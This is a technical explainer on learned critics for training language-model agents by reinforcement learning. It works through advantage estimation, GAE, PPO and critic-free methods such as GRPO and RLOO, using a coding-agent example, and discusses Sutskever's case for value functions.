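# Learned critics and autonomous learning in language-model agents

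## Late rewards and what a critic is meant to add

A language-model agent is a large language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a folder, editing a file or running a program, and receives the result of each action as text. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program or judge (the verifier) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes only at the end of an attempt. A critic is a second learned model that predicts this score from any point during the attempt. Researchers used critics in reinforcement learning long before they applied it to language models. Some prominent developers of language models then dropped critics, and researchers now disagree about whether agents need them and whether a good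 critic would let an agent learn largely on its own.

A coding agent fixing a bug in a large repository might open files, settle on a likely cause, edit the code, run some tests, back out of a mistake and try again. The verifier then runs a hidden set of tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. According to AI Engineer's notes on its Code 2025 event, a speaker on training at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described attempts with hundreds of tool calls and hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens (the word fragments a language model works in). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a smaller set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Either way, the training algorithm gets a single pass or fail for the whole attempt.

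Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a result, and a single final score is a poor guide to this. An agent may find the right file and write a useful test, then fail because of one bad edit. It may also succeed after spending half its effort on detours. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, lists both as problems with rewarding only the final patch. Cursor reports the same difficulty in training its coding model Composer 2.5, where the final reward showed that something had gone wrong but was a noisy guide to where.

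### The policy-gradient update

The *policy* is the language model under training, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. The *state* consists of the task, everything that has happened so far, and the current condition of the files and programs the model is working on. An *action* can be a single token or a whole output. Researchers often treat each token as an action when a model answers a maths question in one go, but for agents, Zhang treats the model's complete response as the action. A *turn* is one such response together with what the environment sends back, and a *rollout*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt from the prompt to the final result. The *return* is the total reward from a given point in the attempt onward. If the only reward is the final score, the return from every point is that score.

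The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the current policy carries on from there. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the policy first takes the particular action a and then carries on. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose that at turn 40 the coding agent would go on to fix the bug in 20 of every 100 continuations, so the value is 0.2. It then writes a small test that reproduces the bug, which raises the value to 0.5, so the advantage of writing the test is +0.3. Fifty turns later the agent overwrites a configuration file, and the value drops from 0.5 to 0.1, an advantage of −0.4. Even if the attempt then fails, a learner given these advantages would make test-writing more likely in similar situations and overwriting the file less likely.

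Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the update that uses this quantity, the policy gradient, in a form equivalent to

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for the policy. The term with ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update follows that direction or reverses it, and its size determines how far the parameters move. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. Weighting by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, as Schulman and colleagues explain, but the true advantage is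 unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

The crudest estimate is the return itself, which gives every token in a successful attempt the weight 1 and every token in a failed attempt the weight 0. Eric Jang writes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), a correction to his earlier podcast remarks about variance, that the noise in this update grows in the worst case with the square of the text's length. The square comes from the covariances between tokens, because a text of T tokens has T(T−1)/2 pairs and the same score multiplies every token's term.

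Subtracting a *baseline* from the return reduces the noise. If the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task, a baseline of 0.2 turns a success into +0.8 and a failure into −0.2. The subtraction does not distort the update on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action about to be taken. The probabilities of all possible actions sum to one, so pushing all of them up by the same amount cancels out:

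$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right] = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Critic-free methods such as GRPO compute the baseline from the scores of other attempts at the same task, and still give every action in an attempt the same weight. A critic's prediction of V(s) can provide a different baseline at each state.

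That alone does not give the good test in the failed attempt any credit. If the weight is the final score minus V(s), and the final score is 0, then every action in the attempt gets a weight of zero or less, including the test. To credit the test, the algorithm has to replace the final score with the critic's prediction *after* the test. Training on a later prediction instead of waiting for the actual return is called *bootstrapping*. It carries a risk that a baseline does not, because a wrong prediction now pushes the policy in the wrong direction. According to slides for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, relying on predicted values adds bias if the value is wrong, and "it always is". Schulman and colleagues regard such bias as more harmful than noise, because an algorithm can average out noise with more samples, whereas bias can leave it stuck at a poor solution however much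 data it has.

### What a critic consists of

Developers usually build a critic by copying the language model and replacing its output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with a *value head*, a layer that gives one number. Given the transcript up to some point, the critic outputs the predicted return.

The training is ordinary regression. The developers collect rollouts, pair each state with the return that followed it, and adjust the critic's parameters φ to shrink the average squared error

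$$\left(V_\phi(s_t) - R_t\right)^2$$

where R is the observed return from step t on. The critic never receives a true value as a target, only individual outcomes, most of them plain zeros and ones. But if 30 of 100 similar states led to success, the prediction with the smallest squared error for them is 0.3, which is about what the value should be.

Training a critic takes more data than it may seem. All the states in one attempt share one outcome, so a rollout of 300 turns provides far fewer than 300 independent examples. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper on game-playing programs, puts the requirement at more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting. Its system used one network to output both moves and the predicted result. A critic copied from a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about code, so that figure may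 not apply to it. The critic's old predictions also become slightly out of date each time the policy improves, because value means expected return under the *current* policy.

Two limits of critics matter especially for agents. First, the transcript doesn't capture the whole state. If a background process has filled the disk and no command has revealed it, two identical transcripts can have very different chances of success, and a critic that works from text alone cannot tell them apart. Second, a critic's predictions don't establish what caused an outcome. Zhang classes critics as predictive proxies for credit unless someone checks them against real continuations or deliberate interventions. For example, a critic may have learned that long transcripts tend to fail without having any information about which action caused the failure.

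A critic also differs from a *process reward*, which is an extra reward for an intermediate step. A process reward changes what the policy learns to maximise, while an accurate critic only assigns credit to individual steps for reaching the goal, without changing that goal.

### Sutskever's argument and the DeepSeek-R1 objection

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known recent case for critics in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Under the usual method, he said, a model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps and learn nothing until someone grades its solution. A value function, the usual name for what a critic tries to learn, lets the learner "short-circuit the wait until the very end". A chess player who loses a piece can tell that the last few moves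 were bad without finishing the game. Likewise, a model might spend a thousand steps on one approach to a maths or programming problem and conclude that it is a dead end. It could then use that conclusion as a signal about its earlier decision to try that approach.

Sutskever also compared value functions with emotions. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotional processing through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions, hardcoded by evolution, modulate the human value function in some important way. This is weak evidence, because it is one case recalled from memory and the injury may have damaged more than emotion. Even if his interpretation is right, the case would show that people rely on something like a critic, but not whether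 regression on test results can produce one as good.

Chess is also a favorable example, because a lost piece stays lost, whereas a coding agent can undo a bad edit with one command. This is close to the objection that Patel put to him, which comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI's paper on its reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO and no critic. The paper argues that predicting the final reward from a partial response is "inherently difficult", especially when the only reward is for the outcome. It says long reasoning makes this harder, because the model increasingly reflects on and revises what it has written, so an early passage may not survive into the answer. It adds that the value model needs a lot of memory and computation, because it is usually about as large as the policy.

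The argument about revision conflates two difficulties. A critic estimates the policy's chance of success, not the outcome of any one attempt, so if the policy would succeed half the time from some point, 0.5 is a perfect prediction. Revision makes that chance harder to estimate, because the critic has to judge whether the policy will notice its own error. The fact that a policy can recover from most of its mistakes creates the second difficulty. Making a mistake then hardly lowers the true value, so even an ideal critic's estimate would hardly change at that step.

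DeepSeek's own experiment gives limited support to the pessimistic view. It compared GRPO with PPO, the standard method that uses a critic, on a set of maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting, which relies partly on the critic's later predictions, but came close to it when the critic served only as a baseline. PPO therefore did best when it made no use of the ability that Sutskever praises, as one would expect if the critic's predictions midway were poor. However, the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task, and comparing final scores does not measure the critic's accuracy.

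By contrast, some evidence from coding agents suggests that unfinished attempts hold usable information about how they will end. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to predict the final reward from the first part of an attempt. In training experiments, this method scored 1.9 percentage points higher than a baseline that runs every attempt to the end, and used 52.7% fewer tokens for the policy and judge together. But the judge applies rubrics written for the task and stage, so the result does not show that a value head can extract the same information by regression.

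Sutskever gave no evidence in his reply to Patel. He called the objection a "lack of faith in deep learning", granted that the learning might be difficult, and said he fully expected developers to use value functions in the future, if they were not doing so already. The later return to a critic in the training of GLM-5.2, a large language model, is consistent with that forecast. He said a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he also conceded, in a remark people repeat less often, that anything one can do with it one can do without it, "just more slowly". He considered it a more fundamental problem that models generalise so much worse than people do.

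### Three claims of rising strength

Later in the same interview, Sutskever claimed much more for value functions than efficiency. Patel had pointed out that a teenager learns to drive without a prebuilt, verifiable reward. Sutskever answered that teenagers have a value function, an immediate sense of how well they are driving, which lets them correct themselves without an external teacher. There are at least three claims here, and evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one.

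1. **A critic gives better credit where a verifier exists.** The tests still decide what counts as success, and the critic only helps to work out which steps led there. The evidence this calls for is a pair of training runs with the same model, tasks, verifier and computing budget, one with a critic and one without. The budget matters because the critic is itself a large model, and a critic-free method could spend the same resources on more attempts. It also helps to check the critic's predictions directly, by running many continuations from the same point and comparing their average return with the prediction.

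2. **A critic allows learning from single attempts that nobody can repeat.** To train *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and compared them with one another. A maths question permits that. A negotiation with a customer or a change to a live database does not, and feeding the old transcript back into the model restores the text without restoring the world, a problem that Zhang discusses under the name of limited replay. A critic could supply the missing comparison from what it has learned on other tasks. Companies already have data of this sort: Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and can put out an updated model after about five hours. The reward there still comes from outside, through the users. To test the claim, researchers would have to give the agent each task once, with no resets, and compare the critic with cheaper baselines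 such as a running average of past scores. A win for critics on benchmarks that allow unlimited retries would not settle it.

3. **A critic allows learning where no external reward exists.** This is the claim about the teenage driver, and the way critics learn counts against it at the outset. A critic fits its predictions to returns, and without rewards there are no returns to fit. Its judgment would have to come from somewhere else. For people, Sutskever's candidate is evolution. For a language model the likeliest source is earlier training on tasks that did have rewards, in which case everything depends on how well the critic generalises to new ones, and poor generalisation is the very weakness that he considers most fundamental in current models. A policy that trains on a critic's approval alone may also learn to reach states that the critic overrates. Sutskever calls the human value function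 very robust but makes an exception for addiction, which looks like the same failure. He said that there is probably a way to give models something comparable, and that circumstances prevented him from discussing it. A fair test would withhold all rewards on an unfamiliar kind of task, let the agent train on its critic's predictions, and then measure its success with a verifier that played no part in training either model.

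## How PPO turns value predictions into credit for single steps

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method for training a language model with a critic, can use the critic's predictions in two ways. It can subtract them from the final score to reduce noise, or it can use them in place of the final score. A parameter called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the mix, so whether a training run is relevant to any of these three claims depends partly on its value of λ.

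Suppose the coding agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, overwrites a configuration file, tries to repair the damage, and submits. The attempt fails, so the final reward is 0. The critic predicted the agent's chance of success before each of the four actions as 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Assume for now that these predictions are correct. Writing the test then raised the agent's chance of success from 50% to 60%, so it was a good action in an attempt that failed for another reason.

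### The temporal-difference error

The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, compares the critic's predictions before and after an action:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here r is the reward for the step, which is zero for every step but the last, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor that shrinks rewards more the further away they are. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes γ = 1, meaning no discount, as common practice for language models. This is hard to avoid with long outputs, because even with γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away would count for less than one ten-thousandth of its size. The example uses γ = 1 throughout.

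Nothing remains to be earned once the attempt is over, so the value after the last action is 0. The four errors are:

- writing the test: 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10
- overwriting the file: 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40
- attempting the repair: 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10
- submitting: 0 − 0.10 = −0.10

If the critic is correct, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage, because the reward plus the value of the next state averages out to Q(s,a). When the action is a single token, one TD error is enough because, as *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) points out, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. But the same tool call may fail on one occasion because of a network error and work on the next, so its TD error also includes the luck of that one response.

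The four errors sum to the final reward minus the first prediction, 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, because each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once. The critic's intermediate predictions only determine how this total is divided among the actions.

### Generalized advantage estimation

A TD error looks one step ahead. The algorithm could also wait two steps before it consults the critic, or three, or until the attempt ends. For the first action this gives four possible estimates of the advantage:

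- after one step: 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10
- after two steps: 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30
- after three steps: 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40
- at the end: 0 − 0.50 = −0.50

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in their 2015 paper, takes a weighted average of these estimates. The one-step estimate gets the weight 1 − λ, each later one gets λ times the weight of the one before, and the estimate that uses the actual outcome gets whatever is left. At λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the average is about −0.14. The same average has a simpler form as a sum of TD errors in which later errors count for less:

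$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

A program computes the estimates backwards from the last step, because each one equals that step's error plus γλ times the next step's estimate. In the example with λ = 0.5, it starts with −0.10 for submitting, then gets −0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.15 for the repair, and continues back to the first action.

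| Action | Value before | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.50 |
| Overwrite the file | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| Attempt the repair | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Submit | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Writing the test gets a positive advantage at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 its advantage is almost as negative as that of the mistake that ruined the attempt. The critic still makes some difference at λ = 1. A constant baseline of 0.50 would give all four actions −0.50, but with the critic, submitting gets only −0.10 because failure was already likely by then.

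The first action's advantage changes sign at a λ of about 0.23 and is −0.46 at 0.95, which Yuan and colleagues call the usual default. At that default, however, an error 100 steps later has a weight of only 0.95^100, or about 0.006. PPO for language models usually treats each token as a step, so if 100 tokens separated the test from the overwriting, the overwriting would barely affect the credit for the test.

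The default λ came from other kinds of task. Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on balancing a pole and on simulated robots that learned to walk and stand up. For the two-legged walker, the best results came with λ between 0.96 and 0.99 and γ slightly below 1. With these settings, the estimate extends roughly 20 to 70 steps ahead, which is well under a second of simulated time. The walker also received a reward at every step, mostly for moving forward. A coding agent might receive its only reward after 100,000 tokens, so the λ that worked best for walking is weak evidence of which λ would work for coding.

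### The clipped objective

GAE produces one number per action, which PPO uses to update the policy. The plain policy gradient takes one optimization step on a batch of attempts and then discards the batch, which is wasteful when attempts take a lot of time or compute to generate. Taking many steps on the same batch makes better use of it, but the policy soon differs from the one that generated the attempts. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), this often leads to destructively large updates.

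PPO keeps track of the change with the ratio between the action's new probability and its probability when the attempt was generated:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A typical ε is 0.2.

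Suppose the agent had a 30% probability of writing the test and a 30% probability of overwriting the file when it did each. At λ = 0, writing the test has a positive advantage, so raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 36%, a ratio of 1.2. Above that, the clipped term is the smaller one and stays constant, so raising the probability further has no benefit. Overwriting the file has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability increases the objective, but only down to 24%. Taking the minimum of the two terms allows PPO to correct changes in the wrong direction. If updates for other actions raise the probability of overwriting the file to 40%, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and lowering the probability still increases the objective.

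The clip removes the incentive to move further but does not strictly limit the movement, because all actions share the same parameters and an update for one can change the probability of another. Clipping still worked much better than leaving it out in the 2017 paper's tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

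Clipping does not protect against wrong credit. At the start of each round every ratio is 1, so the gradient of PPO's objective equals the ordinary policy gradient, and the advantages determine whether each step becomes more or less likely. If the critic wrongly gives the test a negative advantage, PPO still makes small updates that lower the test's probability.

### The critic's own targets

PPO trains the critic alongside the policy, by squared-error regression on a target. The simplest target is the return that followed, which is 0 for all four states in the example. Another option is the old prediction plus the GAE estimate. At λ = 1 this gives the same zeros. At λ = 0 it gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Each of the first three targets is the critic's prediction for the next state, and only the last is the real outcome. The failure therefore affects the predictions for earlier states gradually,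 over many rounds of training.

λ therefore appears in two places, and the two settings need not agree. A developer can train the critic on actual returns and still use its later predictions to compute advantages for the policy. Yuan and colleagues recommend this split for long reasoning, with λ = 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. They argue that a reward at the end of a long answer otherwise fades to nearly nothing before it reaches the early tokens, and that regression on the critic's own predictions tends to be unstable. Schulman and colleagues had tried both kinds of target on their simulated robots in 2015 and noticed no difference, which again suggests that lessons from short horizons don't carry over.

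The policy update must also use the predictions the critic made before it trained on the same batch. To explain why, Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the critic fits the batch perfectly and has no TD errors left. In the four-state example, such a critic would predict 0 at every state, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the failure.

A critic can't learn accurate values from its own predictions alone. If no verifier ever scored an attempt, the last state would have no target. A critic that predicted 0.7 everywhere would then have a TD error of zero at every remaining step, and so would one that predicted 0.2 everywhere. Bootstrapping passes information about rewards back to earlier states, but that information must first come from outside the critic, such as from a verifier's score.

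### What a wrong prediction does

Now suppose the critic, correct so far, predicts 0.40 for the state after the test instead of the true value of 0.60. At λ = 0, the first action's advantage changes from +0.10 to −0.10, so the algorithm makes a good action less likely. At λ = 0.5, the advantage drops from −0.14 to −0.24. At λ = 1, it stays at −0.50 because the prediction cancels out of the sum.

The second action's advantage changes too, rising by 0.20 at every λ (for instance, from −0.60 to −0.40 at λ = 1). The wrong prediction is thus both the baseline for the second action and a bootstrapped prediction for the first.

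Only bootstrapping distorts the update on average. To see this, suppose that some mistake adds an amount c(a) to the advantage estimate of each action a in a state s. Its average effect on the policy gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,c(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_a c(a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The step uses what OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* calls the log-derivative trick, the rule that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. A baseline depends only on the state, so an error in it adds the same constant c for every action, and the sum is still zero, as it is for a correct baseline.

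A bootstrapped prediction comes from the next state, which depends on the action. An error in it can be large for one action and absent for another, so it generally causes a *bias* in the average update that more data can't remove. Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between writing the test, which leads to a true value of 0.60, and editing the code at once, which leads to 0.40. The correct advantages are +0.10 and −0.10. If the critic predicts 0.40 after both actions, then at λ = 0 both get an advantage of −0.10, their effects on the policy cancel on average, and the policy learns no preference for the better action. If the critic instead predicts 0.30 after the test, the test gets −0.20 and the average update favours editing, the worse action.

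The same equation also shows that a critic can overrate every state by 0.2 without doing damage on average, even at λ = 0, because the error adds the same amount whichever action the agent takes. The differences between its values for the possible next states do need to be correct, and a test that only checks whether the critic's predictions have the right average would miss errors in those differences.

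Waiting for the real outcome avoids the bias but adds noise, or *variance*. At λ = 1, writing the test gets an advantage estimate of +0.50 in the 60% of continuations that succeed and −0.50 in the 40% that fail. The average is +0.10, which is the true advantage, so the punishment in the failed attempt was bad luck and not a systematic error. But the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.49, nearly five times the size of the effect. The agent would have to write the test from the same state roughly 100 times before the average was two standard errors above zero. At λ = 0, a correct critic gives +0.10 every time, as long as writing the test always leads to the same state.

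λ sets the exchange rate between the two problems. With γ = 1, a mistake in the prediction k steps ahead enters the estimate with the weight (1 − λ)λ<sup>k−1</sup>. At λ = 1 this is zero for every later prediction. Schulman and colleagues state the result in the same terms: λ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. γ below 1 introduces it even when the critic is perfect, because the discount changes what the algorithm is estimating. In their experiments relying on the next prediction alone caused so much bias that performance was poor.

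Yuan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They conclude from a derivation that an arbitrary value function adds no further bias to the policy gradient. The derivation correctly drops the baseline, but the terms it keeps still contain the critic's predictions for later states. The conclusion therefore holds at λ = 1, but below 1 it holds only if the critic is accurate or its errors happen to cancel. Training the critic and the policy with different values of λ does not by itself create bias, however, and their recommendation needs only this weaker claim.

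### Learning before the reward arrives

In some textbooks, a value function that serves only as a baseline does not count as a critic. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose standard textbook is quoted in ISIR's teaching slides *Being Actor-Critic*, reserve the term "actor-critic" for methods that bootstrap, because "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias" and a lasting dependence on the quality of the learned model. Developers of language models use "critic" more loosely, for both roles.

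The distinction matters for Sutskever's claim that a value function lets a model learn from a dead end before anyone grades its solution. PPO can't do this at λ = 1 on complete attempts, because the estimate for every action includes the final reward, which isn't available until the verifier has run. Even so, a critic can make learning less noisy. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup to train a terminal agent, with λ = 1 and a full-size critic.

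If the only reward comes at the end, any update before then has to use a prediction in place of that reward. Suppose the algorithm stops the example after two actions and uses the critic's prediction of 0.20 as the outcome. The first action then gets credit of 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 and the second gets 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40, even though the agent has not submitted anything. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.70 at that point, the two actions would get +0.20 and +0.10, and the update would reinforce overwriting the file.

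The original PPO algorithm worked this way. It ran the policy for a fixed number of steps, often far fewer than a whole attempt takes, and used the critic's prediction at the cut in place of the remaining rewards. It therefore bootstrapped even at λ = 1, so to tell whether a system waits for the outcome, one has to know both λ and whether the system cuts attempts short. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models, mainly to save training time. It computes advantages from unfinished answers and updates the policy while generation continues. This carries the same risk as in the example. *Partial Advantage Estimator for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that GAE has a large bias on incomplete attempts, and reduces it by using only part of the resulting estimates. Its experiments used simulated robots and a strategy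 game, so it is unclear how large the problem is for language models.

A low λ allows early learning but does not guarantee it, because a developer may compute short-range advantages and still wait for attempts to finish before updating anything. In that case, the critic's predictions improve how credit is divided among steps, which concerns the first of the three claims, but the agent learns no sooner.

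Between these cases lies a rule that recent work on language models uses to adapt λ to the length l of the output:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The rule comes from *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which sets α to 0.05. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with α = 1.5. The two values make the algorithm behave quite differently. The weights in the GAE sum add up to about 1/(1 − λ), a rough measure of how many steps the estimate spans. Under the rule, this span is α times the length of the answer. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, α = 0.05 gives a span of 500 tokens, while α = 1.5 gives 15,000, which is longer than the answer itself.

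| Setting for a 10,000-token answer | λ | Span in tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next prediction only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Usual default | 0.95 | 20 | practically 0 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 | 0.998 | 500 | about 2 in a billion |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.99993 | 15,000 | 0.51 |
| Actual outcome only | 1 | unlimited | 1 |

With α = 1.5, the final reward carries about 73% of the weight on average over the answer, and about half at the first token, where its share is lowest. The rest is spread over thousands of value predictions, each with a weight of at most 1 in 15,000. This setting is therefore close to waiting for the outcome. In the four-action attempt, the rule gives a λ of about 0.83 and an advantage of −0.36 for writing the test, so PPO still punishes the good action. The rule also depends on the output's length, so it can't be applied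 until the output is complete.

A good result with α = 1.5 is thus mainly evidence that a baseline which changes from state to state is useful. It is much weaker evidence that a critic's predictions are good enough to replace the outcome. The usual default and α = 0.05 are harder tests of those predictions, because under those settings the early tokens of a long answer get practically all their credit from the critic.

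## How credit is estimated without a learned critic

Without a critic, developers can calculate a baseline from other attempts at the same task, which takes little extra computation. Values partway through an attempt are harder to estimate, because developers have to run the task again from that point or find several attempts that happened to reach it.

In the failed attempt from the previous section, the agent writes a useful test, overwrites a configuration file, attempts a repair and submits. The values before these four actions are 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, so the correct advantages are +0.10, −0.40, −0.10 and −0.10.

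### Comparing whole attempts

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy attempts the same task G times, and the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in the attempt gets this same number. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the first is the failed attempt above. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives −1 to all four actions in the first attempt, including the useful test.

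REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each attempt with the average of the others. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, use it to train language models on human preferences:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

The other three scores average 0.67, so every action in the failed attempt gets −0.67.

RLOO excludes the attempt's own score because a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the actions being scored. GRPO's average includes that score, but this has little effect. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) rewrites RLOO's advantage as the reward minus the full group average, multiplied by G/(G − 1), which in this example is −0.5 × 4/3 = −0.67. Including the attempt's own score therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor and doesn't change the direction of the average update. *What Broke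 & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the difference modest at reasonable group sizes.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much each task counts. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives that success an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half succeed. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.875 and +0.5. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) warn that the division can produce disproportionately large updates for very easy and very hard tasks.

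Giving up credit for single steps saves a lot of memory. With PPO, developers typically keep the policy, a reference copy of it and the critic in memory, while GRPO needs only the first two, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Kazemnejad and colleagues report that the critic takes up 112 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that little is lost without a learned critic. They say that if only the complete answer earns a reward, the algorithm should treat the whole answer as a single action. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noise does less damage than it would to a policy that starts from random parameters. In their test of PPO on chat replies, the reward rose steadily as λ increased to 1, where the advantages no longer depend on the critic's later predictions. But a chat reply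 is a much easier case than an agent's attempt with dozens of turns, because a single score then has to cover far more decisions.

### Groups that all score alike

If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, and the only remaining gradient comes from the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). For a task that the agent solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight attempts have all successes or all failures. When Xu and Ding (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, the share of attempts in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%.

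A common remedy, dynamic sampling, is to keep making attempts until the group contains at least one success and one failure. If p is the chance of success, Xu and Ding show that this takes on average

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

attempts. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5 but about 20 at p = 0.05. If an attempt takes 131,000 tokens, as in the agent set-up that Zhang cites, 20 attempts come to some 2.6 million tokens.

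A critic could still distinguish between actions when every attempt fails. If it correctly predicted a value of 0.05 before an action and 0.15 after it, the action would get a credit of +0.10 at λ = 0. But the critic would have to learn these values from successes elsewhere, such as earlier attempts or similar tasks.

Groups also cause delays, because the algorithm can't compute a group's advantages until its slowest attempt has finished. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, most attempts took less than 133 seconds, but one group had to wait 508 seconds for its last member. They report that a method without groups could collect a batch 4.35 times as fast by taking the first 24 of 48 attempts to finish. The simulation measured only time, and this rule would drop the slowest attempts from training, which may well be attempts at the hardest tasks.

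### Running means

The baseline that needs the least computation is a running mean of all rewards so far in training. If the agent has succeeded in 30% of its attempts across all tasks, each of the four actions in the example gets −0.30. This works with a single attempt per task, but the baseline doesn't depend on which task the agent is working on or how far along the agent is. A success on a task that the agent solves 95% of the time still gets +0.70. The running mean also lags behind the current success rate of an improving policy. The update is still correct on average, but it is noisier than necessary. Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO's baseline much more effective.

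Xu and Ding instead keep a separate running estimate for each task. It consists of a count of successes α and a count of failures β, both of which fade over time:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \alpha \leftarrow w\alpha + R, \qquad \beta \leftarrow w\beta + (1-R)$$

The factor w is smaller when the policy has changed more since its last attempt at the task. Suppose the success and failure counts are both 4, so the estimated success rate is 0.50. If the next attempt fails, every action in it gets a credit of −0.50. With w = 0.9, both counts shrink to 3.6, and adding the new failure raises the failure count to 4.6. The baseline for the following attempt is therefore 3.6 / 8.2, or about 0.44.

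This method did about as well as GRPO on five sets of maths competition problems. Its single answers averaged 56.0% accuracy against GRPO's 55.7%, and a majority vote over 32 answers was right 63.8% of the time against 60.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the new method also chose tasks with uncertain outcomes more often. It needed eight attempts at every task beforehand to set the initial estimates.

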